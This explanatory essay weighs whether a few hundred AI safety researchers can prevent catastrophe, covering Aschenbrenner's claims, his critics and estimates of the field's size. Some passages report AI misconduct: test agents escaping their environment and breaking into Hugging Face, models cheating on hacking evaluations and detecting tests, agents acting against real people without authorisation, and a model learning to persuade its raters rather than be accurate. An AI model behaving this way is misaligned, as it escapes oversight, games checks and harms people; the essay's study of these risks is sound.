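# Can a small group of AI safety researchers prevent catastrophe, and how large should the field be?

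## What does AI safety work consist of, and who does it?

AI safety is the study and practice of preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces the worry about such harm to founders of computing such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. But the field barely existed before 2017, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice. Engineers, civil servants, academics and campaigners now work in the field, but it is still small compared with the industry that builds AI. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested in 2024 that so few people might have to prevent a catastrophe, and whether they can depends first on what the work involves.

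### Frontier AI and the catastrophes in question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Unlike a chess program, a general-purpose system can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. A few frontier companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build these systems. Each system is built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Computers adjust the weights automatically during training. Because no engineer writes the resulting behaviour line by line, developers often cannot explain why a model did something or predict what it will do next.

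Many frontier systems now work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with little supervision, using software tools and the internet. People have fewer chances to catch an agent's mistakes than a chatbot's, because an agent acts directly, while a chatbot's bad advice does no harm until someone follows it.

AI safety researchers worry most about two kinds of catastrophe. One is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For example, an agent might copy itself onto computers its developer does not own and keep running after the developer tries to shut it down. Nothing that severe has happened, but in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident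 and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed". OpenAI regained control, so the event falls well short of the definition.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a true loss of control would require a system to have the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. The tendency could arise by accident. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

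Experts disagree sharply about how likely a loss of control is. Some find it implausible, while others take the possibility of human extinction seriously. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough to cause a loss of control. That judgement already looks dated after the July incident, in which agents worked together for days before their developer noticed.

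The other catastrophe is misuse for mass harm, in which an AI system helps a user who wants to hurt people. For example, a chatbot might help someone without laboratory training make a biological weapon. In 2025, several frontier companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help of this sort. It is uncertain how much such help raises the danger, since an attacker still has to obtain materials and carry out difficult procedures, and legal limits hamper the studies that would settle the matter. Even so, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years.

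These outcomes are catastrophes, rather than serious accidents, because people might not recover from them. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) discusses human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. She also warns that a small group could use AI to gain and keep unprecedented power over everyone else.

### The main kinds of work

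Alignment is the attempt to get an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Some writers reserve the word for methods that would still work on systems smarter than people. Alignment is difficult even in modest cases. In another experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, human feedback on a model's answers made the model better at convincing the people who judged it without making its answers more accurate.

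Interpretability researchers study the inside of a model to find out why it produces a given output. If they succeed, they could spot a harmful tendency that never shows in the model's answers.

Researchers in AI control, a newer line of work, assume that alignment may have failed. Redwood Research, the non-profit that introduced it, designs monitoring and restrictions meant to work even when a model is trying to get around them.

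Evaluation, or testing for dangerous abilities, measures what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. Part of it is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) opens with four experts in a London government building trying one approach after another to get a chatbot past its refusal to help with a biological weapon. Test results are getting harder to trust, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Testing also carries risks. The institute has disclosed that agents in one of its routine tests took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

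AI security means protecting AI systems and their weights from theft, tampering and attack. It matters for both catastrophes, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without its developer's safeguards or supervision. The term is also used more loosely. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) links the change to a stronger focus on security risks, including risks to national security. Someone who works in "AI security" may therefore protect a company's servers or study how criminals might misuse a chatbot.

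Policy and advocacy make up most of the non-technical work. Policy researchers advise officials and help draft laws, while advocates try to persuade politicians and the public that the risks deserve attention. The two overlap, and 80,000 Hours gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that probably introduced many policymakers to the subject. Other people recruit, train and fund those working in the field. MATS, for example, trains newcomers through a funded fellowship in which they do research under a mentor, and Coefficient Giving is the field's largest funder.

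Not everyone counts all of these people as part of the field. Casper and Mindermann leave policy research out of their document, but they define technical work more broadly than many others do. They include "societal resilience", which covers work such as patching vulnerable software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Under that definition, a biosecurity specialist who has never trained a model could count as part of the field.

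### Who employs these people

Frontier companies employ safety staff, who can study models before anyone outside the company does. Much of their work informs release decisions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published a framework that calls for extra safeguards when a model shows signs of dangerous abilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections than it had used before. Its tests had not shown that the model crossed the relevant threshold for weapons-related abilities, but the company could not rule out that further tests would.

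Governments have set up institutes to build similar knowledge within government. Britain's AI Security Institute dates from 2023 and was founded on the argument that responsible action on AI requires technical expertise in the heart of government. It sits within a government department and has £66 million a year. It tests leading models before release, briefs policymakers and pays for outside research, including a first round of 60 alignment projects announced in February 2026. It also runs joint tests with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Staff move between AI companies and government; for example, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI.

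Non-profits do some of the most closely watched safety research. METR measures what frontier AI systems can do, especially whether they can carry out AI research themselves. Redwood Research studies the risk that AI systems will act against their developers' interests. The two handle their distance from AI companies differently. METR says on its fundraising page that it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier companies, while Redwood lists Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies it advises.

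Universities supply both research and students. Contributors to the Singapore document include academics from Berkeley, Oxford, Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore, and staff of Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. A survey of a few well-known organisations in San Francisco and London would miss many of these contributors.

Academics also make the field harder to measure, because many of them teach or do other research as well. Surveys often handle this by counting full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is the amount of work one full-time person does. Five professors who each spend one day of a five-day week on AI safety count as five people but one FTE.

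### Safety research and capabilities research

Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful. Casper and Mindermann write that safety research aims to make AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". The word "merely" is important because a good deal of work does both.

For example, a company that stops its AI agents from deleting the wrong files, or from obeying hidden instructions on a web page, makes them both safer and easier to sell. Casper and Mindermann say that doubts about reliability and security are holding back the adoption of agents, so progress on these problems helps innovation as well as safety. Someone who researches agent reliability might therefore be included in one count of the safety field and left out of another.

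Some safety researchers argue for deliberately speeding up particular AI abilities. A post on Redwood Research's blog argues for accelerating AI systems' conceptual reasoning, the kind of thinking that philosophy requires, because alignment work depends on it. This is risky because a system that reasons better about alignment may also reason better about other things. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some critics think the field has done more harm than good so far, partly by drawing attention to AI's economic potential and so speeding up its progress. If those critics are even partly right, adding more people to safety jobs would not automatically reduce the danger.

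### Four conditions for preventing a catastrophe

To prevent an AI catastrophe, a group needs to know about the danger, have enough people for the work, have the authority to act on what it finds, and act in time. Later sections test these conditions. They are easy to confuse, and the July 2026 incident helps to distinguish them.

Warning signs are of little use until they reach the people who make decisions. By OpenAI's own account, an internal team saw warning signs in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those signs were. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had announced the attack without knowing who was behind it.

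Safety work also needs enough people, and this is the condition that the size of the field affects most directly. Three people, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, carried out the outside investigation of the agents' behaviour, spending a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 70,000 messages to get through, exchanged by some 1,200 agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings. A larger field could have sent more investigators, but only if OpenAI had let them in.

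The three investigators worked at OpenAI's invitation and with data that OpenAI provided. OpenAI had the authority to quarantine the model responsible and delay its main training runs because it owned both. The AI Security Institute says that it supports companies' safety decisions, so the companies still make those decisions. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers also face stronger incentives and accountability. Where the obstacle is weak incentives and accountability, hiring more researchers would do little to remove it.

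Time is the hardest of the four to judge. Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues also think that managing a loss of control could take substantial preparation. For misuse, the lag between frontier models and open-weight models gives a rough measure of the time available, since anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards fairly easily. Casper and Mindermann estimate this lag at 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. On that estimate, a team that finds a dangerous ability in a frontier company's newest model has at most about a year before the same ability is available to anyone with the computers to run an open-weight model that has it.

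## Who said that a few hundred people will decide the outcome, and what did they mean?

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the claim in two forms, fifteen months apart. He worked for a charitable fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, according to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* (2026). He later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. After leaving OpenAI in 2024, he published the better-known version of the claim and founded a hedge fund that bets on the growth of AI.

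The two versions are easy to confuse because both stress how few people are involved. In 2023 Aschenbrenner complained that too few researchers were working on a technical problem and wanted many more. In 2024 he wrote that few people understood what was coming and that the fate of the world depended on them.

### 2023: a shortage of researchers

In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (March 2023), Aschenbrenner compared about 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 people doing capabilities research. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He took the 300 from someone else's estimate, which he thought was generous. The 100,000 was a guess, based partly on the 30,000 people who had attended one machine-learning conference.

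The balance was better inside the frontier companies, though the teams were tiny. Aschenbrenner put OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems at about 7 people, in a company of about 400. Anthropic had the best balance, with perhaps 20 to 30 people working on alignment and interpretability out of slightly more than 100. He thought OpenAI would gladly have hired more alignment researchers if it could have found good ones, so he didn't blame the company.

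Aschenbrenner was just as unhappy with what the 300 were doing. Companies mostly aligned their chatbots by asking people to rate answers, then training the model to give answers that people rate highly. That works only while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Aschenbrenner imagined a future system that helps run a business and proposes a long, complicated series of actions and computer code. If no human can follow the plan well enough to tell whether it would break any laws, no human can rate it, and the company can't train the bad behaviour out.

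He thought few researchers were working on this problem directly. He considered some of the mathematical work too remote from real models, and he doubted that anyone could reverse-engineer a very advanced model in time. The companies' plan was roughly to use weaker AI systems to help supervise stronger ones. He thought this might work but should have been the fallback.

Judgements like these change the head count. *psa almost nobody is working on alignment*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, makes the similar observation that most people in AI safety do not work directly on aligning superintelligent systems, but its writers take no side on whether that is good or bad. One commenter estimates in reply that a few hundred people do "direct alignment work". This estimate includes people who improve the alignment of existing models, because the commenter expects many of their techniques to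 carry over to stronger ones. "Almost nobody" and "a few hundred" can therefore describe much the same set of people.

Aschenbrenner wanted an effort on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated covid vaccines, with billion-dollar projects and the best machine-learning researchers in the world. He was fairly optimistic, putting the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI at about 5% over 20 years. The field's slow progress did not discourage him, because he thought so little work had gone into alignment. The same effort, he argued, would not have produced GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. This is a fair reason not to give up, but it doesn't show that a larger effort would succeed, because progress by 2023 would also have been slow if the problem were very hard.

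In the essay, Aschenbrenner also warned readers not to assume that someone else was handling the problem. He wrote that there was "no secret elite SEAL team coming to save the day", and he meant this as an argument for recruiting.

### 2024: a few hundred people who understand

*Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's essay series of June 2024, is mainly a forecast. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then improve so fast that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, would arrive before 2030. In the closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he wrote that perhaps a few hundred people in the world had "situational awareness", his term for a grasp of how fast and how far AI will advance. He said that "the fate of the world rests on these people" for at least the next few years.

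He meant a group that includes company leaders and engineers whose job is to make AI more powerful, not a few hundred safety researchers. In the opening of the series, he places most of these people in San Francisco and at the AI companies. In the closing chapter, he describes the believers around him as those who "invented and built this technology", and adds that he is at most one acquaintance away from everyone who could plausibly run a government AI programme.

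In an earlier chapter, *IIIc. Superalignment*, he estimates that "maybe a few dozen serious researchers" were working on the control of superhuman AI, roughly a tenth of the few hundred. Even if all of those researchers had situational awareness, most of the people who had it were doing other work, and many were building the systems in question. The "few hundred" is therefore not his estimate of the size of the AI safety field in 2024.

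Aschenbrenner also thought their influence would be brief. *IV. The Project* predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the American government will take charge, merging the leading companies' efforts in a programme he calls The Project. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location and, whether or not they were the same people, would work under a government chain of command. He favoured the change because he thought it reckless to leave superintelligence under the sole command of a chief executive, and he expected private companies to fail to protect its weights from foreign spies.

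### Four claims in one passage

The passage about the fate of the world combines four claims:

- Few people understand what advanced AI is about to bring.
- Those few people will decide how things turn out.
- Nobody more capable is waiting to take over.
- Those few people therefore have a duty to act.

A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. Aschenbrenner's favourite comparison, to covid, shows that understanding a danger does not give anyone power over it. In late February 2020, he recalls, he could see that covid was about to sweep the United States while almost nobody took it seriously. All he could do was buy masks and bet against the stock market. A few weeks later the country shut down and Congress spent trillions of dollars, but nobody got to make those decisions by having foreseen the epidemic.

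Aschenbrenner's hedge fund is a smaller example. The Business Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky* (2026) credits his 2024 essay with more or less predicting the vast AI construction boom that followed. He turned US$100 million of investors' money into US$40 billion. Although he had been right about the boom, he lost most of that money in 2026, after chip stocks collapsed in July.

Aschenbrenner does link understanding to power. He writes in *Situational Awareness* that the scientists of San Francisco can still control what they are creating, because they are among the few who understand what they are building. But that argument depends mostly on the fact that they are the ones building it. A university researcher who judged the danger perfectly could not stop a chief executive who badly misjudged it from releasing a model. If a few hundred people do decide the outcome, it is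 because of the jobs they hold, and we can't infer much about how many people have such jobs from the number who understand the risk.

Aschenbrenner's claim that nobody is in reserve does not support the view that a few hundred good people can handle the problem. In 2024 he again denied that any rescuers existed, writing that there was "no crack team coming to handle this", and called this his scariest realisation. He describes people "desperately trying to keep things from falling apart", but does not imply that they will succeed. In the chapter on alignment he complains that everyone is counting far too much on luck and asks for a much more concerted effort. Even in his hopeful scenario, human researchers align only the first systems that are somewhat smarter than people, and millions of automated researchers then do the rest.

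He overstated slightly when he said there was no team, because Britain's AI Security Institute already existed. But the institute cannot give companies orders, and later events look closer to his description than to the alternative. For example, only three people carried out the outside investigation after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

The claim about duty depends most on the others. Someone in a position to change the outcome has a strong reason to try, and the reason grows stronger if nobody else will. Someone who understands the danger but has no such position may have a duty to warn people or look for a more useful job, but that is a different and smaller duty than stewardship of the world's fate. People who accept the duty can also disagree about what it requires. Aschenbrenner thinks that those who "get the call" should join the government programme and serve the free world.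 A reader who believes that a race between governments is the main danger could accept his first three claims and conclude that the same people ought to refuse to join.

### What critics objected to

In a blog post also titled *Situational Awareness* (2024), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who knew Aschenbrenner from the Superalignment team, called the essay one of the most extraordinary documents he had ever read. Aaronson's readers disagreed about it, and some of their sharpest reactions concerned the few hundred people.

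A commenter who signed as "Y" stopped reading at that sentence. Y already agreed that AGI might come soon and worried about an arms race, but found it comical to suppose that tens of thousands of others had not reached the same conclusions from public data. Critics elsewhere went further and compared the passage to a conspiracy theory in which only a small circle knows the truth. They objected partly because they thought it unfair to treat disagreement as a mere lack of situational awareness, which would let people dismiss opposing arguments without answering them.

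The best reply is that Aschenbrenner published his reasoning and dated his predictions, so outsiders could check them. He also wrote that he had almost certainly got important parts wrong. People with a secret doctrine don't usually invite that kind of scrutiny. Y's own reaction supports this reply. After reading a little over half of the document, Y found it very compelling but still thought the estimate of how many people understood was wrong. Y seems right. The objection weakens the head count and is a fair criticism of the tone, but the forecast has to be judged on other evidence.

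A more serious charge is that when an expert tells Washington that a race with China is inevitable, as this essay does, the race becomes more likely. On this view, once officials see AI as a matter of national survival, slowing down looks like losing, even if the rival is far behind. Options that require trust between governments, such as a pause or a joint international project, then become harder to reach.

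Aschenbrenner's defence is that he is mainly predicting that governments will take over, whether anyone likes it or not. That is only partly convincing, because he also makes recommendations. One principle in the closing chapter of *Situational Awareness* is that America must lead, and he uses it to argue against a pause and for building power plants quickly. A stronger reply is that the rivalry would have arisen without him. Governments were likely to notice a technology with obvious military uses eventually, and although The Straits Times reports that policymakers in Washington read the essay, that does not show that it changed any policy.

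Another commenter raised a similar objection with Aaronson, arguing that nobody should start a race towards something nobody knows how to control. Aaronson granted that Aschenbrenner had "only pretty weak rebuttals" to this. But he said that AI that helps malicious people destroy the world might become realistic decades before AI that decides to do so by itself, and in that case it would matter a great deal who got there first. The commenter still disagreed, seeing little comfort in a few decades' delay if everyone died at the end of it.

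Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a response that agreed with much of the essay. He too thought that superintelligence was probably 5 to 15 years away, that a mistake could kill everyone, and that AI developers were not taking the danger seriously enough. He disagreed with Aschenbrenner about whether anyone could learn to control such systems in time. He argued that Aschenbrenner's plan needed major scientific breakthroughs within a few years, in a field that had been slow to produce them, and then near-perfect execution by a large government bureaucracy. Bensinger wanted the United States to lead an international alliance that would prohibit smarter-than-human AI until the science had changed radically. As a first step, governments could confine frontier development to a limited number of monitored computing centres.

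Bensinger's response gives the few hundred people a different task, which is to get governments to agree on a ban. If alignment is out of reach for now, neither a brilliant team of researchers nor one ten times as large can prevent catastrophe, but a ban does not require anyone to solve alignment first. MIRI's priorities follow this reasoning. In a remark quoted in a reply to *psa almost nobody is working on alignment*, Bensinger says that MIRI keeps a very small alignment research team and mainly tries to make sure there is enough time.

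Elsewhere in his series, Aschenbrenner argues that such a treaty would not hold, because any country that secretly broke it might gain a decisive lead, and each would fear that the others were about to do so. This is a weakness in Bensinger's plan, but Aschenbrenner's plan has a comparable one, since a country that wins the race still has to control the AI it has built. Which weakness looks worse depends largely on how hard one thinks alignment is. Someone who puts the risk near Aschenbrenner's 5% will worry more about losing the race, while someone who expects catastrophe by default will worry more that the winner will fail to control its AI.

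### Who understands in 2026

The claim about awareness is the easiest of the four to check, and it looks less accurate now than when it was made. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64% of American adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% think AI is developing too slowly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

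The polls show that many people take the danger seriously, but not how many have situational awareness, meaning a detailed picture of what is coming. A person can fear AI because of a film, and neither poll included a question about whether people expected AI to automate its own development.

Statements by heads of government are better evidence on that point. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI could be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). In 2024 that idea was central to Aschenbrenner's forecast and, by his account, held by only a few hundred insiders. The presidents of the United States and China also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. *The AI arms race has a new front*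 (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Donald Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", without giving details, and that the Chinese account of the talks called for keeping AI "always under human control".

Aschenbrenner had expected something like this. In a companion essay from 2023, *Want to win the AGI race?*, he argued that people who worry about AI tend to forget that society will react. He predicted an intense and clumsy response, as with covid, and noted that polls already showed that most of the public feared AI. Since he knew this, his "few hundred" can only have meant the people who expected superintelligence within the decade and had thought through what would follow. Y's objection suggests that the figure was too low even for that group, although nobody seems to have counted them.

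Aschenbrenner still sees a wide gap between insiders and everyone else. In a letter to investors in late 2026, he wrote that the gap between the AI companies and the financial markets was the widest since ChatGPT. As an example, the Business Times cites a fall in Anthropic's shares after one of its researchers announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, among the most famous problems in mathematics, found with the company's own model. But share prices are a weak test of awareness, because an investor may believe in the technology and still doubt that a particular company will make enough money from it. Aschenbrenner also stands to gain if the markets adopt his view, since Anthropic is one of his fund's largest holdings.

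He argued that insiders could steer events until the rest of the world noticed, and that governments would then take over. Governments have now noticed, but frontier companies still train and release the models. Any influence their staff have over training and release can't come from being the only people who understand what is happening.

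## How many people work on AI safety and security?

AI safety organisations employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time people in September 2025. Perhaps a few thousand people work on severe risks from AI, counting those employed elsewhere. Both figures are rough, because nobody keeps a register of the field and the frontier companies do not publish the size of their safety teams. People who estimate the total have to use websites, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and they disagree about whose work should count.

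### Counting staff at safety organisations

Most people who have counted the field list the organisations they know of, estimate how many people at each do safety work, and add up the results. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, combined three such estimates for 80,000 Hours. For technical safety work, the estimate from AI Watch, a public database, was 196 full-time equivalents (FTEs). The estimate adapted from a method by Gavin Leech, which allowed for academics whose work is only partly relevant, was 580 FTEs. The one adapted from a list by Stephen McAleese was 267.

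Hilton took the geometric mean of the three numbers (the cube root of their product), which is about 312. An ordinary average would have been 348, because one high estimate raises it more. For governance and strategy, the estimates were 151, 100 and 81, with a geometric mean of about 107. The two means add up to roughly 420, and Hilton reported "around 400", with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000.

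Hilton spent about two days on the estimate and doubted that more work would be worthwhile, since 300 and 400 people would both be very few for such a problem. 80,000 Hours had used a figure of 300 until December 2022. Hilton attributed the increase to a better estimate, so it is not evidence that the field had grown. He also thought that about 800 people worked in supporting roles, but this figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 2,357.

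The most detailed count is McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then used their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications to make what he calls "an intuitive guess" at the number of FTEs in each. In September 2025 he published totals of 620 active technical FTEs and 489 non-technical ones. He later revised these to 604 and 500, after commenters pointed out that he had listed one organisation twice and missed some others. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

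The technical list shows that the field is scattered. Britain's AI Security Institute has the largest entry, with 50 FTEs, followed by Anthropic with 40 and METR with 31. More than half of the active entries have five FTEs or fewer, and some are a single person. The field is also young, since about 40% of the technical FTEs are at organisations that did not exist before 2023.

People who know the organisations have disputed several entries. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, compared with McAleese's figure of 10. Another commenter thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while McAleese had listed 30. McAleese gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 non-technical FTEs, but someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of its work was relevant, because the centre also studies AI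 ethics and the humanities. McAleese agreed that some of his non-technical figures might be too high.

Errors like these partly cancel out, but omitting people who work outside the listed organisations is a bigger problem. The same researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said that many academics work on safety, some full time, without belonging to anything called an AI safety organisation. Chinese groups are also missing, including some that openly describe their work as AI safety. McAleese's technical list has only one entry that he identifies as Chinese, a group of ten at Peking University. He agreed that he was estimating the staff of AI safety organisations and using that to approximate the size of the field.

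One commenter tried to estimate how many people McAleese had missed. McAleese's new figures for past years were consistently higher than his old ones, which suggested to the commenter that he kept discovering people who had been doing safety work for years. If that pattern continued, he would still be undercounting by 50 to 100%, and the true technical figure for 2025 would be between 900 and 1,200. McAleese replied that his method had also changed. He now assumed that each organisation had always been as big as it was in 2025, which raised the figures for earlier years whether or not he had missed anyone. The 50 to 100% estimate is therefore weakly supported, although the other objections also suggest that the total is too low.

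Most of the apparent fivefold rise in non-technical staff, from 100 to 500 in three years, probably comes from counting more kinds of people. Of the 489 non-technical FTEs in the published list, 294 are at organisations founded in 2022 or earlier. Some of those organisations have grown, but the 2022 count also used a narrower list and smaller guesses. McAleese's model of the new data gives non-technical growth of about 30% a year. At that rate, 100 people would become about 220 in three years.

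### Safety staff inside the frontier companies

Safety staff at frontier companies are the hardest to count from outside. When the companies declined to say how many they had, the Bloomberg Opinion columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to work it out. Her column, which Mint republished in March 2026, reports that 373 people work full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3.4% of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000.

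Glass.ai searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles, and counted generously. It included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, in which companies pay people to report flaws. Many bug hunters are outsiders, so some of the 373 may not be among the 11,000. Glass.ai also used a broad definition that covered keeping AI systems secure and preventing chatbots from sending users into psychosis, which is a real harm but different from the catastrophes that most safety researchers have in mind.

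OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, and xAI did not respond. Anthropic, which gave the most specific objection, said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" how many people there spend their days reducing risks from advanced AI. That may well be true, since public profiles often don't show what an engineer works on. But none of the companies would supply a better number, and only they have one. A company that spreads safety across every team can also describe a good deal of ordinary product work as safety, so it would need to define what its own figure counts.

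McAleese's figure for Anthropic is 40, about a third of Glass.ai's. The counts are six months apart, but this explains little of the gap, since 40 people would have become only 44 at the growth rate McAleese found for technical staff. The rest of the gap is mostly due to different definitions. McAleese looked for teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and estimated their size from the research they produced. His non-technical list has no entry for Anthropic, though it gives OpenAI and Google DeepMind ten governance staff each. His 40 therefore leaves out Anthropic's policy staff and probably most of the people who protect its systems or its users, many of whom Glass.ai tried to include. Both figures could be roughly right, with about 40 people doing safety research within a larger group of 119 or more working to make Anthropic's models safe and secure.

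The same difference affects McAleese's total for the whole field. His two lists contain 105 FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and nobody at xAI. Replacing those 105 with Glass.ai's 373 raises the total from about 1,100 to nearly 1,400. This is only a rough correction, because it mixes two definitions and counts some part-time people as full-time. It suggests that frontier companies employ more than a quarter of the people who work on AI safety in this broad sense, compared with about a tenth in McAleese's lists.

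### Researchers who work elsewhere

80,000 Hours now uses a much larger number. Qureshi estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. She thinks McAleese's 1,100 may be too low because it covers only organisations that call their work AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* repeats her estimate but adds that not all of these people work on the risk of AI systems seeking power, the danger closest to loss of control. 80,000 Hours doesn't explain on either page how it arrived at this estimate.

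These estimates are also not fully independent, because most of the figures that people quote for the size of the field draw on one person's list. Hilton used McAleese's early list as one of his three inputs, and 80,000 Hours starts from McAleese's 2025 total and raises it.

BlueDot Impact, a training organisation founded in 2021, offers a rough check on the figure of 1,100. 80,000 Hours reports that more than 7,000 people have taken part in its courses and that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. If the field had only 1,100 people, those former students would make up about nine-tenths of it, which is hard to believe of a single course provider. Either the field is much larger than 1,100 or BlueDot counts jobs as safety roles that McAleese would leave out, and probably both are true.

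Published research is better evidence about academics. In 2026, researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. The model read each paper's title and abstract and sorted it into one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and truthfulness, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, under safety, and safety's share rose about 25-fold.

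| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The researchers then searched the safety papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 did, out of 954 whose full text the researchers could find. The dedicated organisations were therefore publishing far more than before, but about 85% of the increase came from people with no visible connection to them. The researchers estimate that the search misses about one in ten connections, which is far too few to change this conclusion.

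In a 2024 forum discussion, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese already suspected that academic safety work had grown faster than the new organisations he was counting, and that the true total could be much higher than his model implied.

The number of papers is only a rough guide to the number of people working on AI safety. One paper may have ten authors who each spent a month on it, and a language model cannot determine from an abstract whether a researcher has taken up a new problem or started calling an old one "safety". The papers also aren't all aimed at preventing catastrophe. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers over the whole period, but another 298 are on adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to make a model fail. Much of that work would be worth doing even if no AI system could ever cause a catastrophe. The researchers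 did not try to judge how much each paper bears on extreme risks, because they found that language models did this badly and that even people could disagree.

The conferences also miss work that the dedicated organisations consider central. Only nine of the 2,328 papers were about AI control, although Redwood Research and others have built research programmes on it. Safety researchers publish much of their work as reports, preprints or blog posts, so the study shows how far safety has spread into ordinary machine-learning research but is weak evidence of the size of the specialist field. Even with these limits, it strongly supports the academics' objection to McAleese's count. A list of 70 organisations will miss most of the people who now write safety papers, even if many of them do so only part-time.

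### How many of them work on alignment?

People in the field also disagree about how many of their colleagues work on its central problem. In June 2026, two people who work on AI safety, but not on alignment, wrote *PSA*, the LessWrong post discussed earlier, after talking to someone who assumed that much of the field was trying to work out how to align superintelligent systems. They first claimed in the title that almost nobody was working on alignment. They later called that title "unnecessarily provocative" and changed it to say that almost nobody was *directly* working on *superintelligent* alignment.

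Their list of people who do such work was short and ended with two question marks. It consisted of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit pursuing Paul Christiano's theoretical research programme; probably Sequent, an organisation announced the day before; parts of Google DeepMind; and some scattered people at universities or working alone. They wrote that most other people in the field did indirect work, such as testing what models can do, assessing risks, studying how misalignment arises, and working on control or policy.

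McAleese lists 4 FTEs at the Alignment Research Center and 8 at the three active organisations he classes as agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems. Google DeepMind's contribution and the scattered individuals would raise the total above 12, but it would probably stay in the dozens.

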